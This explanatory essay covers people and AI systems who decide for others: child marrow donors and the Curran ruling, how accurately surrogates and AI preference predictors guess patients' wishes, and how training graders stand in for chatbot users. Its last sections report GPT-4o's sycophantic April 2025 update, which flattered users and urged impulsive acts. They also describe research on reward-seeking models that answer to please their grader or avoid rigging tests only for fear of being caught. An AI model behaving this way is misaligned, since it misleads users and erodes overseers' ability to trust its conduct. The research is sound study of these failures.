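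In *Curran v. Bosze* (Illinois, 1990) the parents disagreed. Tamas Bosze had a 12-year-old son, Jean Pierre, with leukemia, and three-and-a-half-year-old twins with another woman, Nancy Curran. The twins had met Jean Pierre twice, for about two hours each time, and did not know he was their half-brother. Bosze wanted doctors to test the twins' blood and take marrow from either one who matched. Curran, who had sole custody, refused to allow the tests or the donation. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), she argued that the tests could lead to a transplant, with pain and a slight risk of life-threatening complications.

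The Illinois Supreme Court sided with her. It rejected substituted judgment because a three-year-old has no settled values from which to infer a choice. The court held that a parent may permit a donation only when it is in the donor's best interests. It set three conditions: the parent giving permission knows the risks and benefits, someone the child trusts will provide emotional support, and the donor and recipient already have a close relationship. The last condition mattered because the donor gains nothing physically, so any benefit has to come from the relationship.

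The low medical odds also weakened Bosze's case. Jean Pierre's own doctor, who favoured the transplant, put the chance of a match at 5% at most, the chance of another remission at no more than 50%, and the chance of success after that at around 40%. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 1% chance that testing the twins would save him. Jean Pierre later died.

### The Academy's conditions and the donor advocate

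In 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a policy on children as stem cell donors. Chan and Tipoe (2013), in *The policy statement of the American academy of pediatrics*, set out its five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. no adult relative who is an equally good medical match is willing and able to donate;
2. the donor and recipient have a strong, emotionally positive relationship;
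3. the recipient has some likelihood of benefiting;
4. the medical, emotional and social risks to the donor are as low as possible, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to the donor and the recipient;
5. the parents have given permission and, where appropriate, the child has assented.

The Academy adopted the Illinois court's three conditions with small changes of wording, as the policy's lead author explained in *In defense of the American Academy of Pediatrics Policy Statement* (Ross, 2011). But the policy's fourth condition is more permissive than the ruling, because it counts the sick child's benefit, whereas the Illinois judges counted only the donor's.

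Chan and Tipoe objected to this and proposed a stricter version for Britain. Doctors would have to look for unrelated adults and half-matched relatives before turning to a child. They would also have to show that the patient was likely to die or become seriously ill before the donor was old enough to decide. Half-matched transplants used to fail too often to be a real alternative, but Chan and Tipoe cite five-year survival rates in high-risk leukemia of 77% with half-matched donors, 74% with unrelated donors and 68% with siblings. Every biological parent is a half match, so where results are this good, a parent can take the risk instead of the healthy child, which removes the conflict. The evidence was weaker for other diseases, including sickle cell disease.

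The Academy also recommended a donor advocate for every child being considered as a donor. The hospital normally arranges the advocate, who should be independent of the team treating the patient. The advocate should start work before tissue typing, because a child will find it much harder to say no once the family knows that the child matches. Practice has often been different. Of 73 US transplant centres that answered a survey, 61% said they first gave a related donor's typing results to someone other than the donor.

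An advocate explains the procedure, checks what the child understands and asks how the child feels about it. The AMA's *Asking children to donate bone marrow* recommends a meeting without the parents, since a child who seems to agree may only be giving in. A very young donor cannot assent at all. *A Child as a Donor for Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* describes a case at the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in Brazil, where doctors considered taking marrow three times from a 17-month-old girl for her brother, who had sickle cell disease. Her parents had difficulty understanding the risks, so the transplant team consulted the hospital's ethics committee. The specialists who joined the discussion all worked at the hospital. Two pediatricians from elsewhere had already examined the girl and favoured the procedure, but giving an outside medical opinion is not quite the same as having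 the sole job of speaking for her.

Revera and Frangoul objected that the policy would push parents aside in favour of a stranger. Ross replied that the advocate supplements parents, who may be too preoccupied with the sick child to think through the risks to the donor, and can stop a donation only in very rare circumstances. She argued, for example, that doctors should have refused to take marrow from a girl identified as L.R. for her half-brother, who was in prison for sexually assaulting her. L.R.'s mother gave permission and L.R. did not object aloud, so an advocate without the power to block the donation could have done little to help her.

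A more practical worry is that involving an advocate could delay the transplant. Leukemia can return while people deliberate, and transplants work less well during a relapse. The *Curran* litigation took three months from Bosze's petition to the final order, with Jean Pierre in relapse throughout. But that was a lawsuit between parents that went to the state's highest court and back. An advocate who starts before tissue typing can talk to the child during the medical tests, which should add little or no time in most cases. The worry is more serious if a hospital appoints the advocate late, or if the advocate objects and nobody has decided in advance who will settle the matter.

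### What happens to the donors

The physical risks are small. In the figures Chan and Tipoe collected, between 6% and 20% of donors have minor complications such as pain and fatigue. Major or life-threatening complications, such as reactions to the anaesthetic or nerve injuries, follow 0.1–0.3% of marrow donations. A machine can instead collect stem cells from the donor's blood, but major complications are then more common, at about 1.1%, mainly because children may need sedation and a tube in a large vein. Doctors in the *Curran* case put the risk of death from a general anaesthetic at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If all 670 or so American child donors each year gave marrow, one or two might have a major complication.

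The psychological effects are more common and harder to interpret. MacLeod and colleagues, whose work Chan and Tipoe summarise, found that about a third of sibling donors felt that doctors and relatives had limited their chance to refuse. Two-thirds described the experience as mainly positive, and all of their siblings' transplants had succeeded. Only donors whose siblings' transplants had failed described it as mainly negative. Some of that distress is surely grief, which a sibling who had not donated would feel too, but donors also reported guilt and blame.

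Donors whose siblings die therefore seem to need the most help, but they may not get it. *Audit of Psychosocial and Palliative Care Support for Children*, a 2021 review of New Zealand's national transplant centre, found that staff had offered psychological support to only 14 siblings, or 9%. Three donors had lost the sibling they donated to, and staff had offered support to only one of them.

The best recent numbers come from interviews that Switzer, Bruce and colleagues (2026) conducted before donation with 133 pairs of donors and parents, recruited through 29 US centres, and reported in *Factors Associated With Pre-donation Health-related Quality-of-Life*. One donor in five reported very poor psychosocial quality of life. Donors who understood the process better tended to be doing better. Parents overestimated how well their donor child was doing. In the notation of the kitchen example,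 E was too high, as we would expect if a parent's hopes for one child distorted their view of the other. It could also be an ordinary misjudgment, since parents can misread a quiet child even when no transplant is involved. Comparing these parents with parents who face no such choice would help distinguish the two explanations.

Donating may not have caused these children's unhappiness. In *Children who donate blood or marrow need more support*, a plain-language summary of the study, Motl (2026) notes that the donors felt better than siblings of patients who had unrelated donors. She advises that every donor have an advocate and a doctor other than the patient's, and that parents ask for an advocate if the hospital does not provide one.

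### Does the donor benefit?

Parents often argue, reasonably, that the donor gains too by growing up with a living brother or sister. A day or two of soreness and a very small risk of disaster may well be worth it to a child who would otherwise lose a sibling. Chan and Tipoe accept the argument, but only where the patient would probably die or become seriously ill without the transplant and no equally good donor exists. If another donor would do, the child can keep the sibling without having to donate.

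A court can nearly always find this benefit if it wants to. The donor's gain depends on the patient's survival, so it looks largest when the patient's need is most desperate and the court would find it hardest to refuse. The *Hart* judge gave the psychiatric evidence limited weight but still found some benefit to Margaret. Steinfeld similarly complained that the predictions of psychological harm in *Strunk* were "at best most nebulous".

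Courts have sometimes refused to allow these donations, however. In 1973, a Louisiana court would not let parents give a kidney from their disabled 17-year-old son to his sister. In 1975, Wisconsin's highest court refused to let a woman receive a kidney from her brother, a long-term psychiatric patient, because nobody had shown any benefit to him and his guardian ad litem would not agree. With *Curran*, these rulings suggest that the test can exclude donors who have little to gain, but it is less good at measuring how much other donors gain.

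Some ethicists would drop the claim that the donor benefits. Chan and Tipoe report that Dwyer and Vig thought a donation could be justified without it if the closeness of the relationship matched the donor's risk and the patient's likely gain. Ross also thinks parents may properly want a healthy child to donate even when the children have no emotional tie, although doctors may refuse to take part. Chan and Tipoe answer that a small child has never accepted a family duty to donate. They have a point, but Dwyer and Vig at least admit that one child is taking a risk for another. A parent who admits this is more likely to ask how the donor is coping afterwards.

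### A conflict that anyone can see

This conflict exists even when parents love both children, because the person giving permission for the donor is also the patient's parent. Bruce Camitta, a transplant specialist, testified in *Curran* that years earlier a children's hospital in Boston had asked a court to appoint a guardian for the healthy child, because parents who badly wanted the sick child to recover might overlook the risks to the donor.

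Motives were much harder to establish in the *Curran* dispute. Jean Pierre's guardian ad litem asked another witness, the pediatrician Arthur Kohrman, whether he had ever seen malice towards the other parent outweigh a child's interests. Kohrman had, but he did not think motives were the issue as long as the twins' guardian was well informed and acting for them. The judges ruled without deciding whether Curran was spiteful. They did know that Bosze was the father of all three children and that Curran was the mother of only the twins. Jean Pierre's illness was therefore more likely to sway Bosze's judgment than Curran's, though this does not prove that Bosze misjudged the twins' interests or that Curran was impartial.

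A parent's conflict of interest is clear from their position alone, as the parent of both the donor and the sick child. A hospital can therefore appoint an advocate for every child donor before it knows anything about the family, and the parents need not take the appointment as an accusation.

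## Relatives, and now AI models, who predict what a patient would want

An honest mistake about what someone wants is harder to spot than a conflict of interest, but researchers can measure it. Most of their studies involve adults who may one day be too ill to speak for themselves. If that happens, doctors turn to a *surrogate*, such as a husband, daughter or close friend, and ask for substituted judgment, meaning the choice the patient would make.

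### Testing a relative's guess

The ideal test would compare the surrogate's decision with what the patient wants at the time, but a patient in a coma cannot say. Researchers instead recruit people who can still answer, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains. They ask each person whether they would want treatment in an imagined case, such as a major stroke that leaves them in a coma and on a breathing machine. They separately ask the surrogate to predict that person's answer to the same case.

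*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed those wishes with them, though the standard advice is to do both.

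Later work has barely changed the overall figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. The review's evidence on conversation is more encouraging. In a 1994 study it covers, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were clearly more accurate. In a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. The kind of conversation may matter, since a wife who has heard her husband say that he would hate to be a burden still has to guess whether he would want a feeding tube.

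Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners had reported. More than 80% thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well. But 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, and 42% were wrong about how much it mattered to their partner to choose where to die. People who felt surer were somewhat more accurate, but less accurate than they thought.

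Some of these errors may come from surrogates' own preferences rather than from misreading the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. A surrogate who dislikes risk may know the patient well and still choose too cautiously. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that surrogates' own values also seem to affect what they recommend for patients with dementia.

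Researchers can run a similar comparison with parents by asking parent and child to separately rate the child's quality of life. The parents of young bone marrow donors thought their children were doing better than the children reported. The gap is usually wider for feelings and friendships than for physical problems, which a parent can see. A child who can fill in the questionnaire can also take part in the conversation, so the remedy here is fairly simple.

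### Agreement, chance and direction

The 68% figure is *raw agreement*, the share of paired answers that match. This measure can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes when most people would give the same answer. In the Swiss survey, 94.6% of people would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide. Their partners predicted this correctly 81.3% of the time, while a stranger who assumed that everyone would refuse would have been right about 95% of the time.

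*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this. If A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement we would expect by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a yes-or-no question, C is the share of patients who say yes times the share of surrogates who say yes, plus the share of patients who say no times the share of surrogates who say no.

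Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in another paper titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, show how far the two measures can diverge. They interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, along with a companion each patient had chosen as surrogate. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment for a stroke. Patient and surrogate gave the same answer in 192 of the 200 pairs, so A is 0.96. But 195 patients and 195 surrogates chose the drug, so

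C = (0.975 × 0.975) + (0.025 × 0.025) ≈ 0.951

and kappa is only 0.18. Five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates matched just one of them.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa is too harsh here, and they have a point. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. A low kappa in such a case doesn't show that the surrogates were bad at predicting, because there were too few unusual patients to test them properly.

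*Directional error* shows which way the errors go, which neither measure does. For treatment decisions, it is the number of times the surrogate accepts treatment the patient would refuse minus the number of times the surrogate refuses treatment the patient would want, all divided by the number of decisions. Suppose two groups of relatives each make 100 decisions, for 50 patients who want treatment and 50 who do not, and each group makes 32 errors.

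| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both want treatment | 34 | 48 |
| Both refuse treatment | 34 | 20 |
| Relative accepts, patient would refuse | 16 | 30 |
| Relative refuses, patient would accept | 16 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Directional error | 0 | +28 points |

The two groups have the same accuracy and the same kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance, so a hospital that checked only these measures would see no difference between them. But in the second group, 30 of the 50 patients who did not want treatment would be treated anyway.

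The example also helps assess the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. Surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than chance if patients are evenly divided, since guessing would then be right 50% of the time. But if about two-thirds of patients want the same thing, always guessing the majority answer would do just as well. The pooled 68% doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it mixes easy and hard scenarios.

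Real surrogates err in different directions depending on the decision. In another of the Michigan scenarios, 43 patients would have joined a standard clinical trial, but the surrogates said yes for only nine of them. Surrogates may err the other way on treatment. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive care than patients wanted.

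Errors that mostly go one way are a reason to look further, because ordinary misreadings should go in both directions, while hope, guilt or money would tend to push the same way each time. But such a pattern doesn't prove a conflict of interest. The second group of relatives may have thought it safer to treat someone by mistake than to let them die by mistake. Looking for a pattern also doesn't help much with one family, since most people make only a few such decisions in a lifetime. Anyone who decides for thousands of people leaves a much better record to check.

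### From surveys to a model of one patient

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a statistical model might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences in various situations. A model could then estimate the wishes of an unconscious 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer from the answers of people like her. Critics replied that this ignores how she differs from them.

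*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) suggests training a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, further on material from the individual patient. This could include emails, interviews, health records and, if the patient agreed, social media posts. The model could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then judge how much weight to give the email.

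Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built and tested a simpler version, using data on 1,811 people from the Swiss survey to predict whether each would want CPR. The best of their three models was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted better than the people's own partners.

That result is real but modest. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about 63% of the time. The comparison with partners may also make the models look better than they are, because partners could answer that they had no idea, whereas a model always has to give a prediction.

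More personal data may help. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a project at Stanford and Google DeepMind that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest, correctly, that 85% accuracy on medical choices would easily beat most surrogates, but the Stanford figure is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, 85% of that is 68%, the same as the 2006 figure for relatives.

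### Fifteen people train an agent

The highest figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), in which six of 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to make CPR decisions for them. At four workshops in Singapore, the participants, all aged 40 and over, trained an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to make those decisions.

Participants told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family arguing about CPR. In each, they made their own choice, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the next round.

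Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). In nine of those, the agent had recommended the opposite of the participant's original choice, and the participant changed their mind after reading its reasons. The agent matched participants' original choices in 56 of 75 decisions (74.7%). This is the fairer figure to compare with the relatives' 68%, because relatives in the older studies had no chance to persuade the patient. The study's table of decisions gives a kappa of about 0.5. Of the 19 mismatches, 13 were recommendations for CPR that the participant had not wanted. This may suggest a lean towards CPR, but the numbers are too small to be confident.

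In those nine changes of mind, the agent may have helped people notice what they really wanted, or it may have persuaded them. Researchers could test this by giving some participants equally fluent reasons for the opposite recommendation. If they changed their minds just as often, the 86.7% would mostly measure persuasion. An unconscious patient can't be persuaded, so only the agent's match with the original choice is relevant to predicting what such a patient would want.

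### Which mistakes are worse

Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that a measure is inadequate if it treats the two kinds of error alike. Wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation may cause an irreversible death, whereas doctors and family can still reconsider if the model wrongly predicts that the patient would accept. Ahmad would therefore penalise wrong predictions of refusal more heavily when training a model.

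On this view, a lean toward treatment can be good. If a wrongful refusal counts as three times as bad as unwanted treatment, the first group of relatives in the table scores 16 + (3 × 16) = 64 and the second scores 30 + (3 × 2) = 36, where lower is better. But the weight should come from patients. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live as equal to or worse than death, so they might not accept that treating them by mistake is the safer error.

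Ahmad also warns against forcing a model to make the same recommendations for every group. In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust of hospitals and partly because of real differences in what people want. A model that copies this gap may perpetuate the effects of mistrust, but removing the gap may override sincere wishes. The argument is conceptual and has no data, so it helps define what a fair test has to measure but not whether any existing model would pass.

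### Why nobody has checked against real choices

All the figures so far come from comparing predictions with answers to imagined situations. No published study seems to have tested a personalised predictor against the choices of real patients at the moment of decision. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that their own prototype was not yet finished or formally tested. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that added a patient's statement of values to a written case and tested four commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This can show whether a model's recommendation changes when a patient says that quality of life matters more than length of life, but not whether the patient would have chosen what the model recommends.

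Hospital records are an unreliable standard for checking predictions of what patients want. The 2026 review cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. The would-be designers of a resuscitation aid wrote on a BMJ blog that they immediately had to decide whether to predict the order a patient had or the one the patient would have wanted. A model trained on the orders would learn the hospital's mistakes along with its correct decisions.

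Ahmad is planning a test with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. This would leave out patients who refused treatment and died, and those who recovered may be glad of treatment they would have turned down, so a model that tends to predict that patients want treatment would look more accurate than it is. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from earlier data alone, then compare them with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovery.

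People disagree about what a correct prediction is. Earp and colleagues want to predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, so a fear of needles should not rule out a drip. This is humane, but it makes the predictor harder to check. If a patient refuses the treatment the model predicted, its makers can always say that the refusal came from fear. Anyone testing the predictor would need to decide in advance which refusals count as evidence against it.

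### A prediction is not a decision

Families generally support using a predictor as long as they stay in charge of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported it. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many thought surrogates should determine how to make the decision, regardless of what the patient would have preferred.

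Earp and colleagues agree that people should remain responsible and that the prediction should be one piece of evidence. Their critics doubt that a frightened family could ignore it. To see how much weight the prediction deserves, suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the relative 68%, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are both right about 83% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right only 52% of the time. Such a model could reassure a relative who already agrees with it, but it gives doctors almost no reason to overrule one who disagrees.

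The predictor might also expose a relative's own interests. Earp and colleagues suggest that a surrogate who disagrees with its prediction would have to explain why, and might notice that money or their own emotional needs were influencing them. But a safeguard against a conflicted proxy has to work without that proxy's cooperation, and Earp and colleagues would let families ignore the prediction unless the patient was known to have wanted it. A son who stands to inherit the house could ignore it, and if the patient never gave permission for the use of personal data, he might also decide which emails the model sees.

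Hospitals and insurers also have interests that may differ from the patient's. Some of the surrogates feared that others would use predictions to deny expensive care. Ahmad calls for independent audits, explanations that families can follow and a right of appeal, preferably to people, such as an ethics committee. For each group of patients, an audit should report how often the model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse care and how often it wrongly predicts that a patient would accept it, since a model that erred towards predicting refusal would save money and could still be 70% accurate.

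*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the predictor is unnecessary when there is good evidence of what the patient wanted and has no data to use when there is none. This oversimplifies, because useful evidence is often scattered through years of messages that no relative has time to read. The objection does apply to patients who left little evidence of their wishes, for whom a personal model would probably default to what people in general want.

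The best time to settle these disputes is while the patient can still talk. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the predictor could draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would want, which the patient would then correct and approve. Most people never write one, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out. Correcting a draft is easier than starting from nothing, and the result is the patient's own decision. The directive would still need updating, because roughly 30% of patients change their preferences in ways that are hard to predict. A patient who keeps pulling out a tube is expressing a form of dissent even after losing capacity, and a prediction based on old emails does not justify ignoring it.

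Young children have no earlier settled wishes to predict. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) consider whether AI could instead predict what a child will want later in life. They conclude that such a prediction cannot support substituted judgment, though it might help to work out the child's best interests. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed it. A predictor might have foreseen this. But a child who dies without treatment never grows up to approve of the refusal, so asking what the future adult would want tends to favour treatment from the start.

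## Graders who stand in for users when a model is trained

A chatbot's developer has to predict what millions of people want. It gets many of these predictions from *graders*, the people or programs that score a model's answers during training. Human graders usually don't meet the users, but graders make thousands of judgments, so a developer can check their work for patterns.

### From comparisons to a trained model

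Developers first train a language model to continue text, which gives it broad knowledge but doesn't make it especially helpful. Training from feedback comes later and has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, and the model writes two or more answers to each.
2. A grader reads the answers and picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score, so that its scores match the graders' choices as closely as possible.
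4. The AI model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry formula*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a grader prefers x is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

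The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the graders' actual choices most probable.

The user may have written the prompt, but at the second step a grader who is a stranger to her decides which answer would serve her better. The grader doesn't know her circumstances or have to live with the result. At the fourth step, the reward model replaces the grader and scores the answers. In the notation of the kitchen example, the grader's E estimates the benefit B to the user, and the reward model's score estimates E. For coding and mathematics, developers often replace both the grader and the reward model with a program that checks whether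 the answer passes a test.

The best-known description of human graders dates from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors had graded answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison was equally contested, the contractors split about 84 to 16 on each one, so a reward model that always matched the majority would contradict about one judgment in six. The contractors had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the users they stood in for probably disagreed more.

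No published study seems to compare a leading company's current graders directly with its users. The nearest recent evidence is *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. This suggests that comparing a model's answers loses information about what people want, whoever does the grading, because a grader who sees two similar answers cannot ask for a different kind.

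### A small bonus for agreeing

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is about to quit her job and put her savings into a food truck, and asks whether her plan is sound. Her budget leaves out permits and insurance. One answer points this out and calculates that she will run out of money in the fifth month. The other praises the idea and suggests watching her costs. On quality alone, graders would score the first answer slightly higher, but they also tend to raise the score of any answer that agrees with the user a little, perhaps without noticing.

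| | Frank answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Bonus for agreeing | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Graders choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time with the bonus, but according to the formula, they would choose the frank one 60% of the time without it.

A split of 55 to 45 sounds harmless, but the last step of training exaggerates it. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength called β, that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer instead of the frank one by

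e^((difference in score) / β)

If the model is equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, and the trained model gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time, so almost no users would get the frank answer that nearly half the graders preferred.

The bonus matters most when two answers score closely. The two food truck answers did so only because the graders did not do the arithmetic on the budget. A bonus below 0.4 would have left the frank answer ahead, and if the agreeable answer had been plainly dangerous, the graders would have marked it down by far more than 0.6.

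These graders have little stake in the woman's decision, so this looks like misjudgment, though contractors paid a fixed sum per comparison have a reason not to check a budget. The errors also lean one way, like those of relatives who too often accept treatment. A developer can measure this bias by showing graders the same two answers but changing the question so that the woman asks about a plan a stranger posted online. If the agreeable answer's share falls from 55% to 40%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a bonus of about 0.6 for agreeing with the woman's own plan.

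A model can become more agreeable even if graders don't reward agreeableness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait tended to accompany quality. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when the researchers reversed the correlation. So if a chatbot's warmest answers also happen to be its clearest, rewarding clarity will tend to make it warmer. Training can only select a trait that already appears in some of the answers.

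Training a model on graders' judgments can also make the graders' job harder. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that human graders working under time limits approved more of a model's wrong answers after this training than before it.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

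OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to ChatGPT made the model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

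A fairly small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher and the thumbs ratings score the agreeable answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If they carry 30%, it loses by 0.2 points.

The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on its standard sets of questions, then gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not require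 a sycophancy test before release.

OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said launching had been "the wrong call".

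The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured users' approval, which the model had already been trained to win through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard question sets could have provided a more independent check, but they did not measure sycophancy. The remaining check was the staff testers, whose position was much like that of a donor's advocate who objects at a hospital that has never decided what an objection should do. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B results look good. This is an improvement, although the testers still work for the company that wants to launch.

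### Approval now and interests later

In this episode, users did some of the grading themselves. The food truck woman's thumbs-up is her own judgment rather than a stranger's guess at what she wants, but it is still a poor guide to her interests because she gives it before she knows how the advice will turn out. Five months later, with the money gone, she might rate the same answer very differently, but nobody asks her then. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

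Flattery also makes people worse at judging the model that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. These conversations would count as successes in thumbs-up data, which doesn't include a rating from the other person in the conflict.

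Discounting the woman's approval in the food truck case isn't paternalistic, even though she is a competent adult, because she asked whether her plan was sound and a misleading answer fails by her own standard. If she had already decided and asked only for encouragement, her thumbs-up would be much better evidence that the answer gave her what she asked for.

Whatever duty of loyalty OpenAI may owe its users, its position also gives it a secondary interest in treating their approval as a sign that they benefited, because it gains when they enjoy ChatGPT and come back. The company withdrew the model within days, and its accounts of what happened give no sign that it wanted the model to flatter users.

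### Models that aim at the grader

A model can also learn to aim for the grader's approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The model has some representation of its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

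A model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig the tests on its code but doesn't, because a grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason. Such cases make reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that serves the grader gives the same answers as one that serves users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

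Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that wanted one thing and another authority that wanted the opposite. In one set, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. They trained one copy of the model on that set and another copy on the reverse. If R is the share of programs with single quotes, the gap is

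R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents needed a second authority because, if they had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have inferred that users liked single quotes too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a model may treat that as a test and respond accordingly.

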